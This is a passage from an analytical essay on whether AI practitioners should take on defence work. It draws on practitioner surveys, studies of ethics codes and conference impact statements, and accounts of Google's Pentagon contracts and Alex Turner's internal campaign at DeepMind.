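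The argument about rivals is most convincing for defences against weapons already in use, such as software that helps shoot down attack drones. It is much less convincing when a country would be the first to field a new kind of weapon, because that country would be starting the arms race.

### Who takes the job instead

The effect of a careful engineer refusing a job depends on how they compare with whoever takes their place. Suppose targeting software has ten dangerous faults. The careful engineer would find eight and the replacement five, so refusal leaves three more faults in a weapon that the army will use anyway. Refusal changes nothing if the replacement is just as good, and it may delay or end the project if nobody suitable is available. The engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had seen both replacements and cancellations.

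Some people take defence work partly to influence the customer. When Microsoft bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, its president, Brad Smith, said it was bidding because it wanted to support the people who defend the United States and to have a part in the debate about using new technology responsibly.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, argue that military agencies in turn influence AI research through their funding. They cite an analysis of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found signs that even proposals for "basic" research did better if they matched the department's objectives. Some calls asked for long-term relationships with the department, or for projects that would train students "for the defense workforce". Scientists could therefore believe that they were doing neutral research while helping to develop the army's future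 tools.

The two Montreal researchers recommend refusing military money where possible. They concede that this is harder for junior researchers than for tenured professors, and that international students may face extra risks if they protest. Their moral starting point is that killing a person does profound and irreparable harm. Someone who supports arming Ukraine might agree with that and still think letting an invader win would be worse.

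Engineers also need time to work carefully. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, says the Pentagon has spent tens of billions of dollars on new technologies at "breakneck speed", and warns that this could endanger lives and civil liberties without better oversight. A customer in such a hurry badly needs careful suppliers, but may not wait for them. An engineer in a defence company may do a lot of good if they can delay a delivery until the software is safe, but one who can only write a memo will probably do no better than the ethics staff in civilian companies, who were often told there was no time before the launch.

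### Private vetoes and elected governments

Palmer Luckey, who made virtual-reality headsets before he founded Anduril, argues in Fortune (2026) that decisions about military use should be "in the hands of the people", acting through their government. He says a defence company that imposes limits beyond the law is asking for a "corporatocracy" in which executives effectively control American foreign policy. Trae Stephens, another Anduril founder, warns of an "unelected tyranny of technologists" in *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together* (2026), although he also complains that a broken bureaucracy stifles innovation.

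Some of the people they criticise partly agree. Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. He said in a television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions (Rogelberg, 2026), and he wanted more regulation.

But a company that declines to sell something is not governing anyone, because the government can buy from a competitor or ask the legislature to change the law. A Hoover Institution podcast (2026), in which Dean Ball and Russ Roberts discuss whether a company may insist on red lines in a national security contract, also suggests that the most powerful AI may arrive just when the American republic is least equipped to govern it. Luckey's argument assumes that voters can control what the military does with a product, which is hard if they don't know about it.

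American voters do not seem to want their government to have the power that Luckey would give it. In the Change Research poll, 42% said the company should decide how the military uses its technology, and 23% wanted a compromise. Only 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults commissioned by a technology think tank, reports a similar result.

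Luckey could answer that a poll doesn't have the authority of an election, and that both surveys asked about a heated dispute in which people may simply have sided against the administration. He could add that a company's refusal has more effect when very few companies can supply the product. If one of 50 catering firms won't serve an army base, the army can hire another, but if one of three companies with the best AI models refuses to supply it, that may change what the army can do.

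This makes the charge of an illegitimate veto strongest against the heads of a few leading companies. An ordinary engineer who asks for a different project isn't vetoing anything. The charge is also less persuasive to DeepMind's staff in London, most of whom presumably can't vote in American elections. And it is a better argument for obeying the law than for agreeing to every request. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner argues that a company can work with Western democracies to "beat China" without giving in to all of President Trump's demands.

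### What practitioners think of defence work

Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ran the best-known survey on the subject. In spring 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 (4%) replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

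So few people replied that the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. The true negative share would be about 38% if people with negative views were half as likely to reply as everyone else, and about 13% if they were twice as likely. When the researchers left national defence out of the invitation, the response rate did not clearly change, which is mildly reassuring.

When respondents gave the best reason for defence work in their own words, 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research or funding. When they chose from a list of benefits, they picked interesting problems most often, and just under half picked civic duty. So the moral argument appeals to many practitioners, but some of them would also take the job because the problems interest them.

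The argument about rivals appealed mostly to people who already viewed defence work positively. Among them, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of respondents with negative views.

Answers depended heavily on how the work would be used. The researchers described one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project. Only 42% were willing to work on a project to help American soldiers in combat, even though it involved augmented-reality headsets rather than weapons. The groups were small (the 42% is eight people out of 19), but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

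More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US government or military to do so. Luckey therefore wants practitioners to defer to an institution that many of them trust less than the companies he would restrain.

Machine-learning researchers were more hostile to weapons work. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) replied (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Nearly a third said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took on autonomous weapons, though saying this in a survey is much easier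 than doing it.

A 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, received responses from 1,178 software engineers, a response rate of 1.1%. CSET compared this survey with Georgetown's and reports that most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. RAND asked about comfort, while Georgetown asked about willingness to do the work, and someone can be comfortable with a project without wanting to join it.

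All three surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and the industry's return to defence contracts, so they are better treated as a record of earlier opinion than as a guide to opinion in 2026. There is little newer evidence. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) still relied on the Georgetown survey for workers' views and noted that there was little research beyond anecdotal case studies.

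*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large survey, although its data are from summer 2024. Its 4,260 respondents, most of them in universities, were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health or education. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. That view is hard to reconcile with building whatever an elected government orders and leaving the consequences to the government.

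When the researchers asked people what worried them most about AI, only 0.2% of answers (about seven people) concerned geopolitics. Many more may have worried about it without ranking it first, and some of the 11% who named malicious use were thinking of armies. Still, even people who dislike military AI seldom seem to see conflict between states as the main danger.

### Careers that join AI and defence

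AI practitioners can now work in defence without joining a traditional arms manufacturer. According to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), defence start-ups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025. Other counts differ widely. *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that military money is drawing technology companies away from serving consumers.

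Researchers can move into defence work without leaving their field. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that Helsing's researchers have co-written papers for major AI conferences. Academics may also find more defence funding available to them. Canada plans to increase defence-related research and development by 85%, with AI as a key sector.

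Other arrangements let people work for the armed forces part-time or for a few years. In June 2025 the US Army announced that four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, would join its reserve as lieutenant colonels. They can tell generals what modern software can and cannot do, but their employers also sell to the government they advise. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, reports that the Pentagon's War Force programme offers young technologists two-year posts and promises them access to policymaking.

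AI companies that supply models for classified operations need staff with security clearances. Respondents to the Georgetown survey listed clearance requirements among the drawbacks of Pentagon work. Clearances also divide a workforce, because the United States generally grants them only to citizens, and about a fifth of the respondents who gave their citizenship were not American. An engineer without a clearance may be unable to find out what a colleague is building, or to object to it.

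Practical considerations seem to matter as much as beliefs in these moves. In Morning Consult's *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs*, a third of technology workers said they had become more willing to consider defence technology, at a time when many of them put job security first. The government itself struggles to compete with industry. A defence official told a 2026 intelligence conference that young people can do the same work there on more attractive terms, and that "the mission only goes so far" (AFCEA, 2026).

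### Whether defence work widens or narrows the view

Working in defence should teach an engineer things that civilian AI work rarely does. A roboticist at a drone company probably has to meet export-control officers, which a university roboticist may never do. Engineers at the company also have reason to learn how an enemy jams or captures their equipment, and which uses of it the laws of war forbid. Someone with this knowledge could be very good at seeing how an army might misuse a civilian product.

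A long career in security does not seem to make people complacent about AI either. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports a survey of American national security professionals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. But according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), only 111 people took part, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They included former under-secretaries and retired admirals and generals, whose jobs required a broad view that an engineer who spends ten years improving one sensor may not acquire.

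Defence employers pay engineers to help one side. Suppose an engineer makes a sensor so good at tracking mobile missiles that a rival state fears for its nuclear deterrent and puts its forces on higher alert. The engineer's manager will judge the sensor by its accuracy and may well promote the engineer for it. Diplomats are responsible for considering how the rival will see the sensor, but they may not hear about it until the army has bought it.

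Catherine Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts felt more positive about such work. Experience may correct prejudice, people may adopt their employer's outlook, or those who already trusted the military may have chosen those employers. Aiken told FedScoop that the survey had not shown a causal link between knowing the Pentagon and being willing to work with it.

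Researchers outside defence may also have too narrow a view. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was, on a scale from 0 to 3, for companies and governments to manage various problems. Researchers gave the risks of competition between the United States and China an average of 1.8, the lowest of 13 problems, while the American public gave them 2.5. The wording may explain part of this, since some researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. Researchers with a first degree from China gave an average of 2.3, and those with one from Europe gave 1.6. A person's idea of international security may depend on where they grew up as well as on who employs them.

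Short defence postings might teach practitioners about the military without making their careers depend on it. Someone who spends two years at the Pentagon and then joins a medical-imaging company would know how armies acquire civilian technology, and would no longer need the Pentagon's approval for a promotion. If most people leave these postings for defence start-ups instead, most civilian product teams will still have nobody who knows how an army might use their work.

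## Does awareness change what practitioners do?

People who blame ignorance for practitioners' inattention to international security expect practitioners to act differently once they know more about how their work could affect it, even if nothing else about their jobs changes. People who blame promotion and publication expect informed practitioners to adopt precautions that take an hour and skip those that take a month. If fear is the main obstacle, training will change practitioners' private opinions but little that a manager could see.

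People who want to leave security to specialists expect informed engineers to refer more problems to those specialists, and perhaps to raise more false alarms. No definite prediction follows from the case for defence work, because an engineer who learns how armies use AI might become more cautious or might apply for a job at a drone company.

Hardly anyone has tested whether awareness of security issues changes what practitioners do, so most of the evidence comes from studies of ethics in general. Experiments that assign people to groups at random are the most reliable, since the groups should differ only in how the researchers treated them.

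### Codes, reminders and lectures

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code influences decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the rest.

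Everyone then read 11 scenarios and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based seven scenarios on questions that developers had posted in an online forum, about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty towards customers.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among students or professionals. One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

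With groups this small, the code's true effect on that answer could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 24-point rise. Both groups had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a general commitment rather than with no prompt. Participants only said what they would do, but the experiment probably didn't miss a benefit that would appear at work, because it is easier to promise good conduct in a questionnaire than to practise it on the job.

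The researchers also asked whether any scenario had reminded people of a news story. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence developers more than principles do. But the students who follow the news may already have been more careful. And Volkswagen's own engineers understood the problem well enough to object to their managers, but did not go to the authorities.

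A code also can't make people aware of something it leaves out. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major AI guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17, but dual use and military AI appeared in fewer than half. Hagendorff concluded, mainly on theoretical grounds, that such guidelines usually have no effect on practitioners' decisions.

In another experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their data, their awareness of ethical problems and their technical knowledge of how to deal with them. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when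 they had it.

The engineers also took a psychological test of unconscious bias about gender and careers. Those who showed less bias on the test did not write less biased code, so their attitudes were poor predictors of their work. By analogy, a roboticist might put more effort into preventing misuse if the university already had a simple way to restrict downloads, regardless of their views on war.

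*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a large experiment in which a company gave its employees lectures on gender stereotypes. The lectures made them more aware of their biases and more motivated to correct them, but their decisions did not improve. According to the paper, this was because nobody had shown them how to adjust their judgements. The SIPRI and UNODA workshops teach a method, so they may work better than lectures that only describe a problem.

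### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

Experiments like these last an hour or a few weeks, while a degree has years to shape what people care about. Erin Cech's study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed students at four American colleges: a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and a college that taught only engineering. More than 300 engineering students took part, according to *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), from the National Society of Professional Engineers. Cech surveyed them once a year for four years and again 18 months after they graduated, EdTech Magazine (2013) reports. Following the same people avoids mistaking existing differences between first-year and final-year students for changes that happened during the degree.

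Cech asked students how much they cared about acting ethically in their profession, what technology does and how people use it, and helping others in their communities. Their interest fell during the degree and, according to a summary from UNC Charlotte, did not return among those who took engineering jobs. The students also thought ethics, policy and writing were less central to their programmes than mathematics and science.

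These students had learned the profession's code of ethics. According to eCampus News (2014), Cech worries that graduates know about problems of public welfare but consider them irrelevant when they design something. This suggests that a few more facts would not be enough. It fits better with a broader version of the training view, in which students also learn from what their teachers treat as important.

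The survey can't show that engineering schools caused the decline. Students of other subjects may also become less idealistic as they approach the job market, and some engineering students told eCampus News that Cech's findings did not match their experience. The survey is also more than a decade old and had no questions specifically about war.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, Cech suggested that a single ethics course, kept apart from the "real" engineering, may be part of the problem, and preferred to bring ethics into technical classes. Many of the company studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also recommend teaching ethics within computing courses. These studies rely mostly on interviews in which practitioners describe what they lack. Such interviews are a good way to find gaps in people's education, but they don't show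 that a particular course would fill them.

Students' later projects are a better test of such a course than their opinions or exam answers. A student who has just spent a term on misuse will probably say that it matters, and may write a good exam answer about it, but may still put the swarm code online the following year. An evaluation could compare the later projects of students who had the lessons with those of similar students who did not.

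### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Thousands of researchers had to consider these effects, though the conference gave them no training. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers.

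The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out this way, which the rules allowed for very theoretical or general work. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The most thorough statement thus came from a company that had assigned people to write it, which is a point in favour of specialists.

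Misuse came up much less often than bias or privacy. The words "bias" and "biases" appeared 641 times combined and "privacy" 403 times, compared with 113 for "malicious" and 79 for "surveillance". At most 6% of the statements could have contained "malicious", even if each use came from a different paper. Ashurst and colleagues also list the most common words for areas of application. The least frequent word on that list is "industry", with 73 uses, and none of the listed words refers to war or weapons. Authors can describe misuse in other words, so these counts are only a rough guide.

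Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. They found that 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy and 6% effects on the media, such as fake news. They describe malicious use as a recurring theme but don't count how many statements mention it, and none of their categories covers security or war.

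One paper ended a mostly positive statement by conceding that any reinforcement learning method, which trains a system by trial and error, "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Another said its work was unlikely to make misuse easier because similar technology was already available to anyone. Günzel's fellow students similarly said that someone else would build the thing anyway.

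Most authors had therefore thought about consequences at least briefly, but probably too late to change much. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote theirs near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was well advanced. An author who spots a danger then can still withhold the code, but is unlikely to choose a different subject.

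NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist after a year. The organisers, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist asked whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society, and the organisers gave malicious use and security as examples. They wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors, and said that answering "no" would not be grounds for rejection. Any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for it, but authors could use that page for another experiment instead.

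The guidance has since become more specific. Under the version in *KaliBench* (2026), a paper that tests how well AI models use hacking tools, authors should consider harm from errors, from misuse, and from technology that works as intended. The danger of a good swarm algorithm fits the last category.

Specific questions can change what authors report. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that had used online workers, for example to label images. In 2020, 12% of these papers disclosed what the workers earned. The 2021 checklist included a question about pay, and the figure rose to 54%, though disclosing low pay does not raise it. The checklist also included a question about ethics board review, but disclosure of that only rose from 18% to 19%. Authors could add a sentence about what they had paid, but a researcher who had skipped ethics review could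 not fix that by writing about it.

Responses to a checklist at a different conference were discouraging about attention to misuse. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the forms for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major language technology conference. One question asks whether authors discussed potential risks, which can include dual use, and 53% dismissed it. When authors answered "no" to a question that required an explanation, 45% wrote nothing or at most ten words. Some who claimed to have discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations.

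Jinnath and Zhao treat the 53% as a failure of responsibility, which is probably too harsh, since some research on language has no plausible harmful use. But these authors had been told on the form that risks were worth discussing, so the lack of a prompt can't explain why they said so little. Researchers at security conferences may not get such a prompt. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences and finds that none requires every paper to discuss dual use, though two ask for it in some cases.

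### After a reviewer has pointed out the problem

Researchers can dismiss a general question about risk more easily than a reviewer's specific objection to their own paper. At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public. They compared the old and new versions to see what the papers' authors had done about the concerns.

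The authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 papers. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on possible harms. They had changed the research or how they handled it in only 76 papers (17%), for example by adding a safety evaluation or tightening access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. This is strong evidence that incentives matter, because the authors still knew about the concerns but no longer had a reason to please the reviewers who had raised them.

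Some authors may have disagreed with the concern, which usually came from only one of a paper's three to five reviewers. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview. Three accepted, and one of them called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. The study also excludes anyone who took a flag so seriously that they abandoned the project. The flags covered everything from discrimination to privacy, so the 17% may not apply to misuse by armies.

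Still, some of the changes among that 17% were substantial. The flags also came after the authors had collected their data and run most of their experiments. A reviewer who raised the same concern before the work began might have had more success, because changing a plan takes much less work than redoing a study.

### A more aware industry

Research on companies covers a longer period. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2019 to 2022 often described developers who did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no such issues. More recent studies describe practitioners who can explain why responsible AI matters, even when it isn't their job. In one study from the review, Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. Whatever their own experience with AI ethics work, the practitioners thought people around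 them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Practice also changed. In the early studies, developers who found bias in a model had often done so by accident. Since 2023, many practitioners have reported that their company has a regular procedure for fairness testing. If greater awareness caused the change, that would be good evidence in favor of training.

But changes in practice may instead have raised awareness. Many American and British practitioners first learned about responsible AI from company policies and public debate, and some said they realised its importance when their employer introduced a policy. Europeans often credited the EU's privacy law. Companies also hired specialists during these years, and ChatGPT made AI's faults a common topic of conversation. Because these changes happened together, interviews can't separate the effect of greater awareness from the effect of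 new rules and colleagues.

Practitioners' skills have not kept up with their awareness. Most of the papers in the review report that practitioners, including those assigned to responsible AI work, lack the expertise or training to do it well. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then chose some to justify the model. Generative AI has made responsible AI work harder, because a system that can write almost anything has too many possible outputs to check.

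An engineer who knows that misuse matters could still make similar mistakes, such as removing the word "drone" from a swarm algorithm's documentation while leaving the code as easy to weaponise as before. Awareness without skill might do harm if it convinces people they have dealt with a problem when they haven't.

### How far this applies to security

Teaching practitioners about security could change what they do more than teaching them about fairness, because security is less familiar to them. Most AI developers have heard that models can be biased, so they learn little from another reminder. Misuse was a new idea to the drug researchers who designed toxic molecules, and they went on to withhold the most dangerous details. This is a single case, but it involved a real decision about what to release.

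However, practitioners may have to give up more to act on the knowledge, because restricting a swarm algorithm does not improve it in the way that removing bias improves a hiring tool. If researchers often don't change their methods even after a reviewer objects, they will probably be at least as reluctant to withhold working code because of a distant war.

The evidence is fairly strong that a code, a form or a general reminder has little effect on its own. The evidence on two days of practical training in how to assess one's own project is much weaker, because nobody appears to have tested such training against a comparison group.

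### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would randomly assign people to training and then observe what they release. For example, a research funder could enrol 560 doctoral students in robotics and machine learning who expect to publish code within a year. It would give a random half of them a course like UNODA's at the start and offer it to the rest after the study. It would also pay half of the trained students and half of the untrained students, chosen at random, for two weeks of work on a misuse assessment. This would create four groups of 140: training only, paid time only, both, and neither.

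A year later, the researchers look at what each student has put online, how thoroughly the student documented it and who can download it. Without knowing which group each student was in, experts rate how easily an army or armed group could use the work, then judge whether the precautions match the risk. Without that rating, a course that frightened everyone into hiding their code would look like a success, even though it kept harmless software from firefighters.

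If training alone led students to take better precautions with risky projects, ignorance was a large part of the problem. If paid time alone worked just as well, the students already knew enough and needed a reason to use what they knew. Perhaps only the students who got both would change. If trained students did better on a test of knowledge but released the same code as everyone else, even with paid time, the researchers should ask what the students' supervisors had told them. They could also count how many students contacted an export-control officer and ask the officers how many of those enquiries were worth making. This would test whether informed engineers help specialists or waste their time.

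With 140 students in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share who take suitable precautions. It would be wise to assign whole laboratories together, because students in the same laboratory talk to each other, but this would require more students. Training 280 people would take 14 workshops of 20. By comparison, SIPRI and UNODA ran five student workshops in three years.

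A cheaper version could fill places by lottery when a workshop has more suitable applicants than it can take. The organisers could later compare the public code of those who won a place with that of those who lost the draw. This would measure the effect only on people keen enough to apply. To include people who would not apply, a university could add the training to randomly chosen sections of a compulsory course.

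Companies would be harder to study because they keep most release decisions confidential and each decision involves many people. A large company could still train a randomly chosen half of its product teams and record how often each team delayed a launch, restricted a feature or asked security staff for advice.

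## Does pressure from employees change what companies do?

Better training might lead more engineers to object to risky work, but their objections would achieve little if companies went ahead anyway. If objecting never works, keeping quiet makes sense even for people with nothing to fear. Google staff have twice campaigned against work for the Pentagon, succeeding in 2018 and failing in 2026.

### Project Maven

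Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help the armed forces choose targets. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Afterwards they were wary of any project for the defence industry.

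Google also published a set of AI principles that year. It promised not to design or deploy AI for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, or for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. The ban would presumably have covered targeting software for a drone. It might not have covered a general-purpose model that also translates documents and plans repairs, so Google might have been able to sell such a model to an army even under the original wording.

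DeepMind had made stricter promises. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed that pledge personally, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

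On 4 February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later said in an interview that the principles had not changed. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google can still reject a project under that test, but its employees can no longer know in advance which projects it will reject.

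The staff's victory therefore lasted more than six years. Google may have had other reasons to drop Maven, but some Pentagon officials evidently thought the protests had mattered. According to a March 2026 New York Times report that Turner quotes, they were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract under pressure from staff.

### The classified contract of April 2026

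In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Google's Gemini models were already running on unclassified military systems under a $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). In late April Google agreed to extend that contract to classified networks, although more than 600 employees had written to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse such work. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

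Google has not confirmed the terms. Most accounts of them rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from a single anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed a similar phrase, "all lawful use".

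In the reported contract, the two sides also state that the system "is not intended" and "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

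Lawyers and other experts who spoke to Nolan thought these terms gave the Pentagon no enforceable duty to respect the limits, because the contract uses "should not", which expresses a hope, instead of "shall not", the normal wording for a prohibition. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful. The clause also does not specify who decides what oversight is "appropriate". The Jerusalem Post nevertheless ran a Reuters story about the terms under a headline saying that the contract "restricts military use".

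Google called its deal with the Pentagon responsible. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity. Such work may well make up most of the Pentagon's use of Gemini. The DeepMind researcher conceded that such models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent the deal sets for later models.

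### Alex Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. He has published the fullest account of the opposition to it, but he was one participant, his effort failed, and he could not see what executives said to each other.

At first, Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security agencies whose officers had killed two people in January. Google had already ignored a large petition about these sales. He guessed that the company would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but would care a great deal about losing a few researchers it couldn't replace. Managers could weaken a group of such researchers, though, by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. So he concentrated on Dean, who helped to lead Gemini and had publicly criticised autonomous weapons.

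In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its contract, and Turner feared that Google would soon accept the terms Anthropic was resisting. On 26 February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel asking colleagues to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately about a petition asking Dean to act, and about 250 people signed it within a day or two.

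He also looked for help outside the company. At a conference in Paris, he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner writes that Russell agreed to push for a public statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and promised a poll of its members, but that neither appeared.

In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited Dean and several of the others. According to the New York Times report Turner quotes, the brief made some officials more doubtful about Google because they worried it might back out again. If so, the campaign affected the Pentagon at least as much as Google.

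Meanwhile Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could demand. It would have ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body, with two of its seven seats reserved for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff.

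On 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he would not get an answer for months. Senior managers had repeatedly told him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. At 11.45 one night, he learned from a group on the messaging app Signal that Google had signed one. He left DeepMind on 9 June without another job.

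The company made the deal before anyone senior had evaluated Turner's proposal. He does not report that anyone rejected it or punished him. He spoke up repeatedly to people at the top of the company and still had no effect on the terms, so fear does not explain this failure very well.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He guesses that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This inference is shaky because Dean may have made a threat that failed. Dean did leave Google in August, but no public evidence ties his departure to the contract, and it came too late to show what a threat in March would have achieved. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits, so pressure on Google could at most have led the company to walk away from the deal.

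### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic walked away from the Pentagon. The Pentagon had used its Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

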